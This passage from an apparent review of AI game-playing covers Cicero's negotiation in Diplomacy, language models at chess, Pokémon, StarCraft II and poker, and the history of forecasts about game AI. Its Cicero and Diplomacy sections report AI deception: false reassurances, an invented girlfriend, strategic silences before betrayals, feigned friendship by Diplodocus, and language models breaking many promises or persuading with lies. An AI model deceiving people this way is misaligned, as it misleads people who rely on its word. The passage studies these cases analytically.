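To measure persuasion, the researchers asked players to enter their planned orders before the conversations began, and took Cicero's plans from its planner. They counted persuasion as successful when one player suggested a move and the other made it without having planned to. They counted a commitment as broken when a player agreed to a move and then did something else. The researchers trained a program to find suggestions and commitments in the 27,665 messages.

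| Measure | Humans | Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate when trying to persuade a human | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Success rate when trying to persuade Cicero | 8.6% | 7.0% |
| Messages to humans that led to a broken commitment | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Messages to Cicero that led to a broken commitment | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Messages that human recipients thought were lies | 7.1% | 14.4% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people, and Cicero was also hard to persuade. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it "knows what moves to make", and that it doesn't react much to what other players tell it.

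These figures make it possible to judge Cicero's negotiating separately from its winning, which the 2022 games did not. Cicero persuaded people less often than its weaker opponents did, so it seems to have won mostly through better moves rather than persuasion.

But the players knew they faced programs and, by the end of a game, could usually tell which opponents were programs. This may have affected the persuasion rates, because players might have rejected a suggestion from Cicero that they would have accepted from a person. They also lied deliberately in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to one another. Cicero may therefore have been more persuasive in 2022, when its opponents thought it was human.

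The sample was also small and uneven. It included 24 games, in which humans played France 14 times but England only five, and messages from the same game are not independent of one another. This is enough evidence to show that Cicero was a strong player, but the exact size of the gap in persuasion is uncertain.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) that Cicero often stopped writing to a player before making a move that the player would dislike. On the next turn it would apologize for not having seen the player's message in time. Players often accepted this as an understandable mistake and kept working with Cicero, which by then had a better position. This is one developer's recollection, with no count of how often it happened, but it is some evidence that conversation contributed to Cicero's success.

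Some of what people call negotiation may also come from a program's choice of moves, without any words. Before Cicero, Meta built Diplodocus for games in which players cannot send messages. Zijlstra describes a game in which Diplodocus moved into one of his home centers, then repeatedly ordered its units to support his. The support had no tactical purpose and looked like an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately attacked.

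### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Popular Science's headline on the day of the announcement, *Meta's new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world*, gave nearly the opposite impression.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, looked through transcripts of Cicero's games and concluded that it was "an expert liar". They argue that to make an honest commitment, a speaker must mean it when making it and keep it afterwards, and they give examples of Cicero failing to do each.

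In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England against any invasion there. Once England accepted the promise, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it answered that it had expected Russia to betray it. After a technical failure stopped Cicero from playing for ten minutes, it explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

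Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, gave Meta's defense in a 2022 post that Park and colleagues quote. He said Cicero's design meant it would "never intentionally backstab", because its messages matched the actions "it currently plans to take". On this account, Cicero told the Russian player the truth when it agreed to peace, and later found a better plan.

This defense is partly right, because Cicero based its messages on the move it planned for the current turn. If deception requires misstating a plan at the moment of speaking, many of Cicero's betrayals would not count as deception.

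But the design guaranteed less than Lewis's statement suggests. It tied messages to Cicero's own plans only for the current turn. For later turns, the intended moves behind a message came from a model that imitated human players, so a promise about next year might not match anything Cicero planned to do. The dialogue model also sometimes wrote messages that contradicted its instructions, and the filter missed about a third of them. The intended moves didn't restrict what Cicero said about other subjects, so it could claim to have a girlfriend.

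The North Sea example is the hardest for Meta to explain. As Park and colleagues point out, Cicero had arranged the attack before it reassured England, so a later change of plan can't explain the contradiction. The reassurance was probably false when Cicero sent it. Park and colleagues go further, saying that Cicero planned in advance to build a fake alliance. That claim doesn't fit Bakhtin and colleagues' description of the planner, which considered how messages would affect the current turn's moves but not relationships later in the game. The dialogue model may simply have written what human players tend to write in that situation.

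But Park and colleagues don't need to show premeditation, because their definition of deception doesn't require intent. By their definition, a system deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. A brief from United Nations University also defines AI deception by misleading behavior, and separates it from ordinary mistakes. But the computer scientist James Hendler says in *Would AI Lie to You*, in Communications of the ACM, that lying means intentionally saying something untrue, and that AI systems can't lie because they have no intentions.

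Under Hendler's definition, even the story about the girlfriend was not a lie. Under Park and colleagues' definition, a pattern of promises that Cicero abandoned without warning would be deceptive, even if each promise matched Cicero's plan at the time. Cicero's silences could also count as deceptive. Zijlstra explains that when Cicero planned to attack a player, it generated honest messages about the attack, and the filter then blocked all of them because sending them would have been a bad move. Cicero avoided making a false statement, but the victim still didn't know that Cicero's plan had changed.

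How often Cicero keeps its word matters more than its intent to a player deciding whether to trust it. The examples that Park and colleagues chose can't show how often it does, but Wongkamjan and colleagues measured this by counting every agreed move that a player didn't make, whatever the reason. Cicero broke commitments about half as often per message as humans did.

That comparison favors Cicero, because it wrote nearly twice as many messages per player. The researchers' program found about 1.4 broken commitments per player for humans and 1.3 for Cicero. About half of these were false alarms, according to a check by experts, and the program could detect broken promises only about particular moves, not about alliances in general. The data don't show that Cicero was unusually dishonest, but they are too imprecise to show that it was much more honest than people.

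### Language models at the Diplomacy board

Since 2025, researchers have also tested general-purpose language models at Diplomacy. Unlike Cicero, most of these models have no separate planner, so the same model writes the messages and chooses the moves. Some of the experiments compare games with and without conversation, a comparison nobody has made for Cicero against humans.

In *SPIN-Bench* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview ended up with far fewer supply centers when negotiation was allowed. Their drop was large compared with other models', and DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. The researchers suggest that managing alliances disrupted the planning of otherwise capable models.

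In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small language model. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 scored highest. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 0.65 points in games with conversation and by 3.1 points in games without it. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships held it back because it tended to avoid taking territory from its allies.

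The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Only the lead without conversation was statistically significant, and this doesn't mean the two leads differ significantly. Going by the reported p-values, the difference between them is about 2.5 points with a standard error of about 2.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

Better instructions about moves had a clearer effect. One small model often left its units in place. When Duffy and colleagues forcefully told it to attack, its wins as France rose from three games in ten to nine. As with Cicero, much of a model's success seems to depend on its moves.

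Duffy and colleagues also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models, using another language model as the judge. On average, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. These rates aren't comparable with Cicero's, which are shares of all messages, not of promises. The models most often broke promises to attack together or to support another player's units, but language models also often got support orders wrong, so some of the "betrayals" may have been failed attempts to keep a promise.

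In a separate test of persuasion, a model playing Turkey had one round of conversation to win over six hostile powers, all played by the small model Mistral-Small. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. The test measured only whether the other powers rated Turkey as less of an enemy, so it doesn't show whether persuasion helped Turkey win.

Some evidence suggests that negotiation helps human players. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in messages from human games, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologizing. Players who used more of each tactic tended to gain more supply centers that game year. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in gains. This may overstate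 the benefit of negotiation, since players with good prospects may receive more offers and have more to discuss.

Li and colleagues also found that language models used a different mix of tactics from people, and that training on successful human players' messages made their mix more like that of people. They didn't test whether this helped the models win more games. *DipLLM* (2025) tests a specially trained language model against Cicero, but only in games without messages, so its results cover only the choice of moves.

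## Language models playing games, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, researchers and companies have tested general-purpose language models, which learn mainly from text, on chess, poker, Diplomacy, Pokémon and StarCraft II. In tests up to spring 2026, the models played chess and poker worse than specialised programs, but they were improving quickly. Some papers and headlines exaggerated what the models could do, while others called them incapable based on tests that used old models or a poor interface.

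### What the harness supplies

A language model takes in text, and sometimes images, and produces text. To play a game, it needs a harness, which Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes as the framework that connects a model to the game and enforces the rules. In chess, the harness determines whether the model gets the current position or a list of the moves so far, whether it also gets a list of legal moves, and what happens if it proposes an illegal one. A harness can also supply memory, advice and tools.

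These choices can matter more than the choice of model, so a score reflects both the model and its harness. In *AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo commanded a mixed group of units in a small StarCraft II battle. It won 20% of the time with a bare harness and 87% with one that gave each unit a role, picked out the most important targets and looked up facts about the units.

### "Grandmaster-level chess without search"

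*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, February 2024) described a DeepMind chess program that never looks ahead. The program is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, but it trained only on chess.

The researchers took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess. For each position, Stockfish estimated the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 0.05 seconds on each. This produced about 15 billion examples, and the network learned to predict Stockfish's estimates. To play, it scores every legal move and picks the best, without examining any replies. Stockfish produced its estimates by searching, so the network benefited from search in training even though it does none during play.

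The grandmaster claim rested on a Lichess rating of 2895 in blitz (fast chess) against people. Against other programs, the same network was rated only 2299. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 2895 should score about 97% against one rated 2299, yet both ratings belong to the same network. Stockfish, the program the network learned from, was rated 2713 against programs when limited to 0.05 seconds per move. The network's rating against people was higher than Stockfish's rating against programs, although Stockfish was rated about 400 points higher when both played in the same tournament.

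Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the network a chance to spoil its win. People and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which programs may punish more severely than people do.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Skepticism about DeepMind's Grandmaster-Level Chess*, questioned the higher rating. It estimated that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above those of FIDE, which requires 2500 for the grandmaster title. Lichess also doesn't automatically pair people with programs, so the network had faced only people who chose to challenge it. One of the researchers replied that it had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and had lost only two of 365 games against opponents ranging from beginners to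 grandmasters. The critic then revised the post.

The 6–0 score is decent evidence of grandmaster-level blitz against people, since an equally strong player would win six games in a row at most once in 64 tries. But it is little evidence of strength in slower chess. Grandmasters earn their titles in long games, and, as a commenter on the post pointed out, a player that does no search doesn't improve with more thinking time, whereas a person does.

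The claim to play "without search" also had an exception. The network has no memory of its earlier moves, so in a winning position it could switch between plans and sometimes failed to win. When its five best moves all seemed to have at least a 99% chance of winning, the program used Stockfish, which does search, to choose among them.

The first version of the paper also said that, to the researchers' knowledge, the network was the strongest chess engine without explicit search. Within the month, Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) contradicted this claim. It tested the project's own networks on 1,000 difficult Lichess puzzles, also without search, and the latest ones solved clearly more than DeepMind's.

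In October 2024, the paper's title changed to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which moves the emphasis from playing strength to the research question of whether a network can learn to approximate a planning program like Stockfish. The network is still impressive, and the revised text describes it more accurately. It acknowledges that Leela's networks, also playing without search, are stronger, and it limits the grandmaster claim to human opponents. It also explains that building the best chess program was never the goal.

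### General-purpose models in Game Arena

In August 2025, Google and its data-science competition site, Kaggle, launched Game Arena, where general-purpose models play one another. In its announcement, Google wrote that engines like Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". A launch post quoted in Chess.com's *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess* said the models played "not very well atm".

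Eight models played a knockout tournament to mark the launch. Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess* reports that OpenAI's o3 won all three of its matches 4–0, including the final against xAI's Grok. o3's twelve straight wins are unlikely to be luck, but they came against only three opponents, and a knockout does little to rank the other models.

The permanent leaderboard is better evidence. Its models received only text and had no tools or help checking whether their moves were legal. Google had promised over a hundred matches between each pair of models, while Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying the first ranking used more than 40. With 40 games, the standard error of a score between two equal players is up to 8 percentage points, compared with 5 for 100 games. Forty games are enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not close rivals.

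On February 2, 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Game Arena's chess rankings. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reports that they were much stronger than the previous Gemini generation. Their ratings come from games against other language models, so the rankings don't show how either model would do against a strong human player.

Kelly, a product manager at DeepMind, also says that the models' written thoughts reveal strategic reasoning about ideas such as king safety and pawn structure. This is weaker evidence than the results, because chess books often use such phrases, and a model trained on them could produce a sensible explanation for a bad move.

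Adding search can also improve a model's play. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), another DeepMind paper, tested two ways of doing this. In external search, a separate procedure used the model to propose moves and judge positions. In internal search, the model itself wrote out a tree of possible continuations before choosing a move. Search significantly improved play in chess, Connect Four, Hex and Fischer Random, a form of chess with a shuffled starting position. A result from such a system shows what the model can do with search, which may be far more than it can do by answering directly.

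### Pokémon

In the early Pokémon games, a player explores a large map, trains a team of creatures and collects eight badges before a final series of battles. The games are easy enough for children but take many hours, so they test whether a model can keep pursuing a goal.

In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three badges in Pokémon Red. Its harness gave it images of the screen, a basic memory and a way to press buttons. In May, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, on a livestream run by Joel Zhang, an engineer who didn't work for Google.

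Gemini had much more help than Claude. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, Zhang's harness read information directly from the game's memory and kept a text map of the areas the model had explored. It also let Gemini call on copies of itself, with special instructions, to plan routes and solve boulder-pushing puzzles. Gemini's success and Claude's three badges therefore don't show which model was better at Pokémon.

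Zhang kept adjusting the harness during the first run, which took 813 hours. He left it unchanged for a second run, which Gemini finished in about half the time. The second run is stronger evidence because nobody was fixing problems as they came up, but it shows only that Gemini could finish the game with that harness.

### StarCraft II

*AVA*'s full title describes an agent "for Mastering StarCraft II", the game in which AlphaStar reached Grandmaster in 2019. The paper's language models fought only in 12 kinds of small battle, against scripted opponents and the game's built-in AI. They had no economy to run and never played a full game.

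OpenAI's GPT-4o won 81% of the time in a basic battle but averaged only 30.9% across all 12 battles. It never won the two hardest, one of which involved 64 enemy units. The paper's abstract gives the language models' win rates as 75–90%, which fits only the easier battles. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested control of units in battle rather than full games.

The models apparently didn't have to play in real time, either. The test was set up for two decisions per second, but GPT-4o took an average of 2.3 seconds over each one, so the game must have waited for it. AlphaStar's critics had complained that it acted too fast for a fair comparison with people, whereas this test removed the time pressure that makes StarCraft II hard for human players.

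*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in full games with all three races. In its harness, a planner wrote a plan in ordinary language and an executor turned it into commands. Other components checked both for mistakes, partly against rules written by experts. The opponent was again the game's built-in AI. Each model played 60 games per difficulty level, 20 as each race, against an opponent of the same race.

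At level 6, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 won 73% of its games. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B won 55%, rising to 72% after further training on successful games. At level 7, the retrained model won 73%. These were wins in full games, but the standard is low. An early version of AlphaStar, trained only to imitate people, already beat the built-in "Elite" opponent 95% of the time.

The further training also raised the share of valid commands from the small model at level 6 from 48% to 86%. Some of the model's improvement at the game may therefore have come from writing commands that the interface accepted, with no change in strategy.

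### Poker tournaments and a fixed opponent

In late 2025, nine language models played no-limit hold'em for five days on the website PokerBattle.ai. TechRadar reported the result as a victory for OpenAI's o3, under the headline *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. Each model started with $100,000 in play money, and according to Feedbagel's *AI Poker Tournament Results*, o3 finished with $136,691 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with $133,641.

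That lead was too small to show that o3 was the better player. tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament* gives the length as 3,799 hands and the big blind as $20, so o3 finished about 153 big blinds ahead. Even in limit hold'em, where fixed bets keep the swings small, the result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. Over 3,799 hands that becomes

5 × √3,799 ≈ 308 big blinds,

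twice the gap between first and second place. In no-limit poker the swings are usually larger.

Longer tournaments followed. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 finished only slightly ahead of much cheaper models. GPT-5.2 also came first in *LLM Poker Arena* (Ohanian, 2026), a one-person project in which six models played two-player matches of 1,000 hands each. It won 1,433 mbb per hand, nearly twice what its opponents would have lost by folding every time, so the margin reflects their poor play at least as much as its skill.

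Tournaments between language models can rank them but can't show whether any of them is good at poker. To test this, Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against GTO Wizard AI, a strong program their company sells access to as a training tool. The models had no calculators or other tools. The researchers used AIVAT, the method from the DeepStack experiment, to remove much of the luck from the results. In *PokerSkill*, Li and colleagues tested newer models against the same program, with and without written advice on how to play.

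| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb per hand) | Date reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −1,362 | March 2026 |
| GPT-4o | −649 | March 2026 |
| Folding or checking every time | −646 | March 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 | March 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 | March 2026 |
| Slumbot | −194 | Match played in 2022 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 | March 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | −132 | May 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 with written advice | −57 | May 2026 |

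The advice more than halved GPT-5.5's losses. Li and colleagues note that the rules alone aren't enough for strong play, so the model contributed too. With the advice, GPT-5.5 also lost much less than Slumbot did, though that doesn't mean it would beat Slumbot in a direct match. A loss of 57 is still slightly more than a strong professional's usual winning margin.

An opponent that adapted to the models' habits could probably do better against them than GTO Wizard AI, which plays a fixed strategy. For example, before the shared cards were dealt, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best hands, so an observant player could fold whenever it did. Provost and colleagues think the models are highly exploitable but didn't test this.

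In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues asked models to write poker programs, which then played one another. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs did best. The benchmark tests programming as well as knowledge of poker, and a model that plays poker badly might still write a good program.

### Claims that models cannot play

The opposite mistake is to conclude from one model's poor play that language models can't play. Early evidence seemed to support that conclusion. In August 2025, The Spectator recalled ChatGPT's elementary blunders and illegal moves at chess in 2022, but added that this was "aeons ago" in AI terms.

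Even in 2023, the evidence on whether language models could play chess was mixed. Ruoss and colleagues give GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from that year, a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. It needed the full list of moves so far, which reduced its errors. They left out GPT-4 because an earlier experiment had found it struggled to finish a game without making illegal moves. Someone who tested only GPT-4 could easily have concluded that language models could not play chess, even though GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played reasonable games.

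*LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (Wu and Hu, 2026) makes a general claim in its title, but it tested four models at StarCraft II, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o. Wu and Hu first presented the work at a 2025 workshop, and the models were already old when the paper appeared online in August 2026. None was a reasoning model, the kind trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The results may be accurate for those four models, but they can't support a claim about language models in 2026.

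The experiment also makes it hard to tell how good the models' own strategy was. Wu and Hu gave them a memory of 4,592 situations from five games that a hand-written program had won, and the harness could reuse that program's actions directly. With this memory, GPT-4o mini won 27 of 40 games against the built-in AI at level 5, which the paper compares to an entry-level human player. The harness won 24 when it relied only on the stored games. At level 6 the difference was larger, with 12 wins for the model and seven for the stored games alone, but even that could be due to chance.

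Ma and colleagues overstated both the models' success and their limits. They claim mastery in their title, yet conclude that the models' failure in the two hardest battles reflects the "true capability ceiling" of current models that can process images. The best model in those tests was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. Their conclusion is risky because, in their own experiment, a better harness raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 20% to 87%.

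Poker is the clearest example of a negative claim going out of date. GPT-4 lost twice as much as a player who folds at every opportunity, so a reviewer would have been right to call it hopeless at the game. GPT-5.3, which came less than three years later, lost about an eighth as much as GPT-4. Part of GPT-4's problem was misreading the cards. It sometimes got its own hand completely wrong, while GPT-5.3 confused suited and unsuited cards in about 2% of hands.

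Provost and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that every model remained far below GTO Wizard AI. That was true of the models they tested, which played without tools or advice. Two months later, GPT-5.5 with written advice had closed nearly two thirds of the gap between GPT-5.3 and GTO Wizard AI.

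## What game victories were taken to predict, and what followed

People have used games to forecast when a program would beat the best players, what else a winning program would be able to do, and how soon useful applications would follow. Computers beat the world chess champion 30 years later than predicted in one well-known forecast, and beat a top Go player about eight years earlier than predicted in another. The wins did not bring most of the general abilities that commentators expected, though several scientific programs later reused AlphaGo's methods.

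### Ten years for chess, ten years for Go

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture he had written with fellow AI pioneer Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the lecture's four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or qualitative statements.

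Simon had little evidence for his forecast, and he warned his audience that successful programs were still very few. One could tell the letter O from the letter A, another designed small electric motors, and a third played "a pretty fair game of checkers". The chess program he and Newell developed with Cliff Shaw took more than an hour per move, according to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollection of someone who had read about that program and laughed at the forecast because they knew "too much about chess" to believe it.

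When the ten years were up, the best program played like an ordinary club player. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 40 years after the lecture, four times as long as Simon had predicted. The forecast was obviously about playing strength, and hardly anyone reads it differently, though a strict reader could say it has never come true because Deep Blue won a match and not the title.

Rapaport and Simon (1998) discussed the forecast by email a year after Deep Blue's win. Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is generous, because he was right that computers would eventually win at chess but badly wrong about the date, which was the part people could check.

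The forecast was also wrong about how a computer would win. Newell and Simon wanted their program to choose moves roughly as people do, by considering a few promising ones. *ComputerChess History*, which dates from shortly before Kasparov's defeat, attributes the forecast's failure to the difficulty of modelling human thought. But Deep Blue won without modelling it, by searching far faster than any computer of the 1960s could have.

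The theorem Simon predicted took about as long. In 1996 a program by William McCune, of Argonne National Laboratory, proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The proof only partly fits Simon's wording, because a person had already proposed the theorem.

After Deep Blue's victory at chess, some people expected Go to take far longer. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* in 1997 that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat the best players. By 2014, Go programs had improved a lot. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest, told *Wired* that it would take maybe ten years, but added that he didn't like making predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that programs had been improving by about one dan, or grade, per year, and at that rate might beat the world champion in about a decade.

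AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Bostrom's estimate depended on programs continuing to improve at the same rate, and DeepMind's neural networks produced faster progress. The forecasters may still have been reasonable, because someone who gives ten years as a best guess usually allows some chance of two, and a single early arrival can't show whether that chance was set too low.

### How one clause decided the StarCraft forecast

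*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey ran in May and June 2016, a few months after Lee's defeat, and asked about 32 milestones, including beating the best human players at StarCraft II. The combined forecast was an even chance of this within six years.

News reports repeated the forecast without its conditions. Lubin, writing for Inverse, told readers that bots would likely "beat us at Starcraft" after six years. Readers of that version could have thought the forecast was fulfilled well ahead of time when AlphaStar beat two professionals in December 2018.

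AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) prints the full question, which was more demanding. The program had to win at least half its games against the best human players, "given a video of the screen". AlphaStar instead received lists of units and their properties, even in the later version that had to move a camera. It also hadn't shown that it could win half its games against the very best players.

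Korzekwa therefore treated the forecast as still open in 2019. A year later, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) dated AI's arrival at professional level to 2018. These judgments are compatible because the second concerned only whether a program could beat professionals, regardless of how it observed the game.

Even the clause about video leaves unclear whether a program could learn from lists of units and then play from the screen alone. The Effective Altruism Forum's copy of a 2023 scoring of the survey argues that this would count, because "given" describes what the program receives when it plays and doesn't restrict its training.

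*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) judged that ten of the 32 milestones had happened, compared with the roughly nine that the experts had expected by then. It measured accuracy with a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The experts scored 0.21, where a perfect forecaster would score 0 and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

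The first version of the post gave them 0.19. Its author then changed two verdicts, deciding that nobody had met the StarCraft milestone after all and that a program could now explain its moves in a game to a layperson. The StarCraft verdict had no effect on the score. The method gave that milestone a 50% chance, so the squared error was the same either way:

(0.5 − 1)² = (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25.

The entire change came from the milestone about explaining moves. The method gave it a 10% chance, so its error rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average over 32 milestones. One disputed verdict on an event forecast as unlikely can therefore change the average more than several on events that forecasters gave about even odds.

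Rethink Priorities concluded that AI had progressed more slowly in games than the surveyed experts expected, and faster in text generation and coding. The evidence about games is weak because the survey asked when a milestone would be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could reach it within a year if it chose to, but the scoring counted only what labs had publicly done. If no lab wanted to spend money on a StarCraft program that played from video, the milestone would count as missed even if labs could easily have reached it.

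The same scoring was more lenient for poker than for StarCraft. The survey's milestone was playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and the median forecast was three years. AI Impacts' post *Atari early* compares this with a program that beat elite professionals in 2019, the year Pluribus did so. But Pluribus started every hand with the same number of chips, while tournament players have to manage a stack that grows and shrinks until they are out. If poker had been scored as strictly as StarCraft, that forecast might have been marked wrong too.

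The wording of the questions also changed the forecasts. When the survey asked in what year AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 song, the median answer was ten years away. When it asked other respondents for the chance within ten years, the median was 27.5%. Grace and colleagues found a much larger gap on their broadest questions. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, but put the automation of every occupation 122 years away, even though a machine that can do every task can do every job.

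### Hofstadter and Dreyfus on what a win implies

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry.

Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about chess in February 1996, when Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said a machine could play well without deep thinking, just as an airplane can fly without flapping its wings. In 2023 he said in an interview that later progress in AI, including language models, had undermined some of his most basic beliefs.

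Hofstadter's original guess was a reasonable inference from human players. A human champion learns chess with the same brain that handles conversation and other tasks, so great skill at chess suggests an ability to learn other difficult things. Deep Blue's designers gave it chips that could only evaluate chess positions, so its wins were not evidence of any ability with poetry.

A single general-purpose language model can play poker and write software, as a person can, but its game results are still a poor guide to its other abilities. In 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct played chess better than GPT-4, which was more capable at most other tasks.

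The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked a related inference in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the anthology for which Samuel's checkers program played Nealey, had defined progress in AI as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward reaching the moon. He thought AI research repeatedly had early success on easy tasks and then diminishing returns.

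Dreyfus also made fun of the chess programs of the time, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old beginner. In 1967 a newer program, Mac Hack, beat Dreyfus himself, to the delight of AI researchers. He answered that he had only described the programs that existed when he wrote. His defeat was embarrassing, but it didn't affect the argument about the tree, because a program that could beat him at chess might still be no closer to general intelligence.

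Chess programs kept improving as their search got faster, until Deep Blue beat the world champion. Dreyfus's argument held up much better for general intelligence, which Deep Blue's methods brought hardly any closer. He argued that early success isn't enough evidence that a method will reach its goal, but this can't show that a particular method will fail. In 1965, nobody could have told from how well a program played chess how far its methods would lead.

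### The "AI effect"

AI researchers, for their part, complained that critics discounted their successes. Pamela McCorduck wrote in her history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't really thinking. People now call this the AI effect. Hofstadter described the same pattern in the book that contains his chess forecast. He called it Tesler's Theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and stated it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet."

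The complaint is fair when critics can't name any result that would change their minds, or when they quietly drop a test once a machine passes it. It's less fair to someone like Hofstadter, who had said publicly what he thought champion chess required and later admitted he was wrong. Deep Blue's victory was evidence about chess as well as about computers, and people could fairly conclude from it that chess can be won by calculation.

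Some criticism after a win also rests on new evidence. Stuart Russell, for example, criticized Go programs after the cyclic attack on KataGo, and calling his criticism a case of the AI effect would ignore what that attack revealed.

Soon after AlphaGo's victory, the 2016 survey asked when a program would beat the best Go players after training on no more games than those players had played. It estimated that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life and AlphaGo 100 million against itself. The new question raised the bar honestly because it was about a different ability, learning from limited practice, and because the survey stated the condition in advance and collected forecasts for it. The combined forecast gave an even chance that a program would meet the condition within 17.6 years.

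### Chess as the fruit fly of AI

In the 1960s the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used in many of their experiments. The comparison suggested that chess was worth studying for what it could teach about intelligence in general. Chess was cheap to work on and had clear rules, and researchers could measure progress by playing games.

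In *Is Chess the Drosophila of Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), the historian Nathan Ensmenger argues that the choice of chess shaped the field. Competitions rewarded programs that searched deeper, so researchers focused on faster search and neglected how people choose moves, which had interested Newell and Simon. They produced very strong chess programs but learned little about human thought. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made the same complaint in *Science* after Deep Blue's victory, comparing computer chess to a version of genetics in which scientists had spent their time breeding fruit flies for racing.

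As researchers got better at designing machines specifically to win at chess, a chess victory became a worse sign of general progress, because those machines had less in common with programs for anything else. This criticism applies less to AlphaZero, whose method also worked for Go and shogi.

The companies also influenced what the public concluded from the matches. In *Deep New* (2019), the media scholar Paolo Bory compares newspaper, broadcast and documentary coverage of Deep Blue and AlphaGo. IBM and the press presented the chess match as a fight between humanity and an obscure but humanlike machine. DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as a new and more transparent kind of AI from which people could learn. Bory concludes that the companies used the spectacle to promote their products.

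The change in tone can't have come entirely from the technology, because AlphaGo's neural networks were, if anything, harder to understand than Deep Blue's hand-written rules. Professionals did learn new moves from AlphaGo, so the story about learning from the machine had some basis, but this friendlier story was not evidence that the program was easier to inspect.

### What later programs reused

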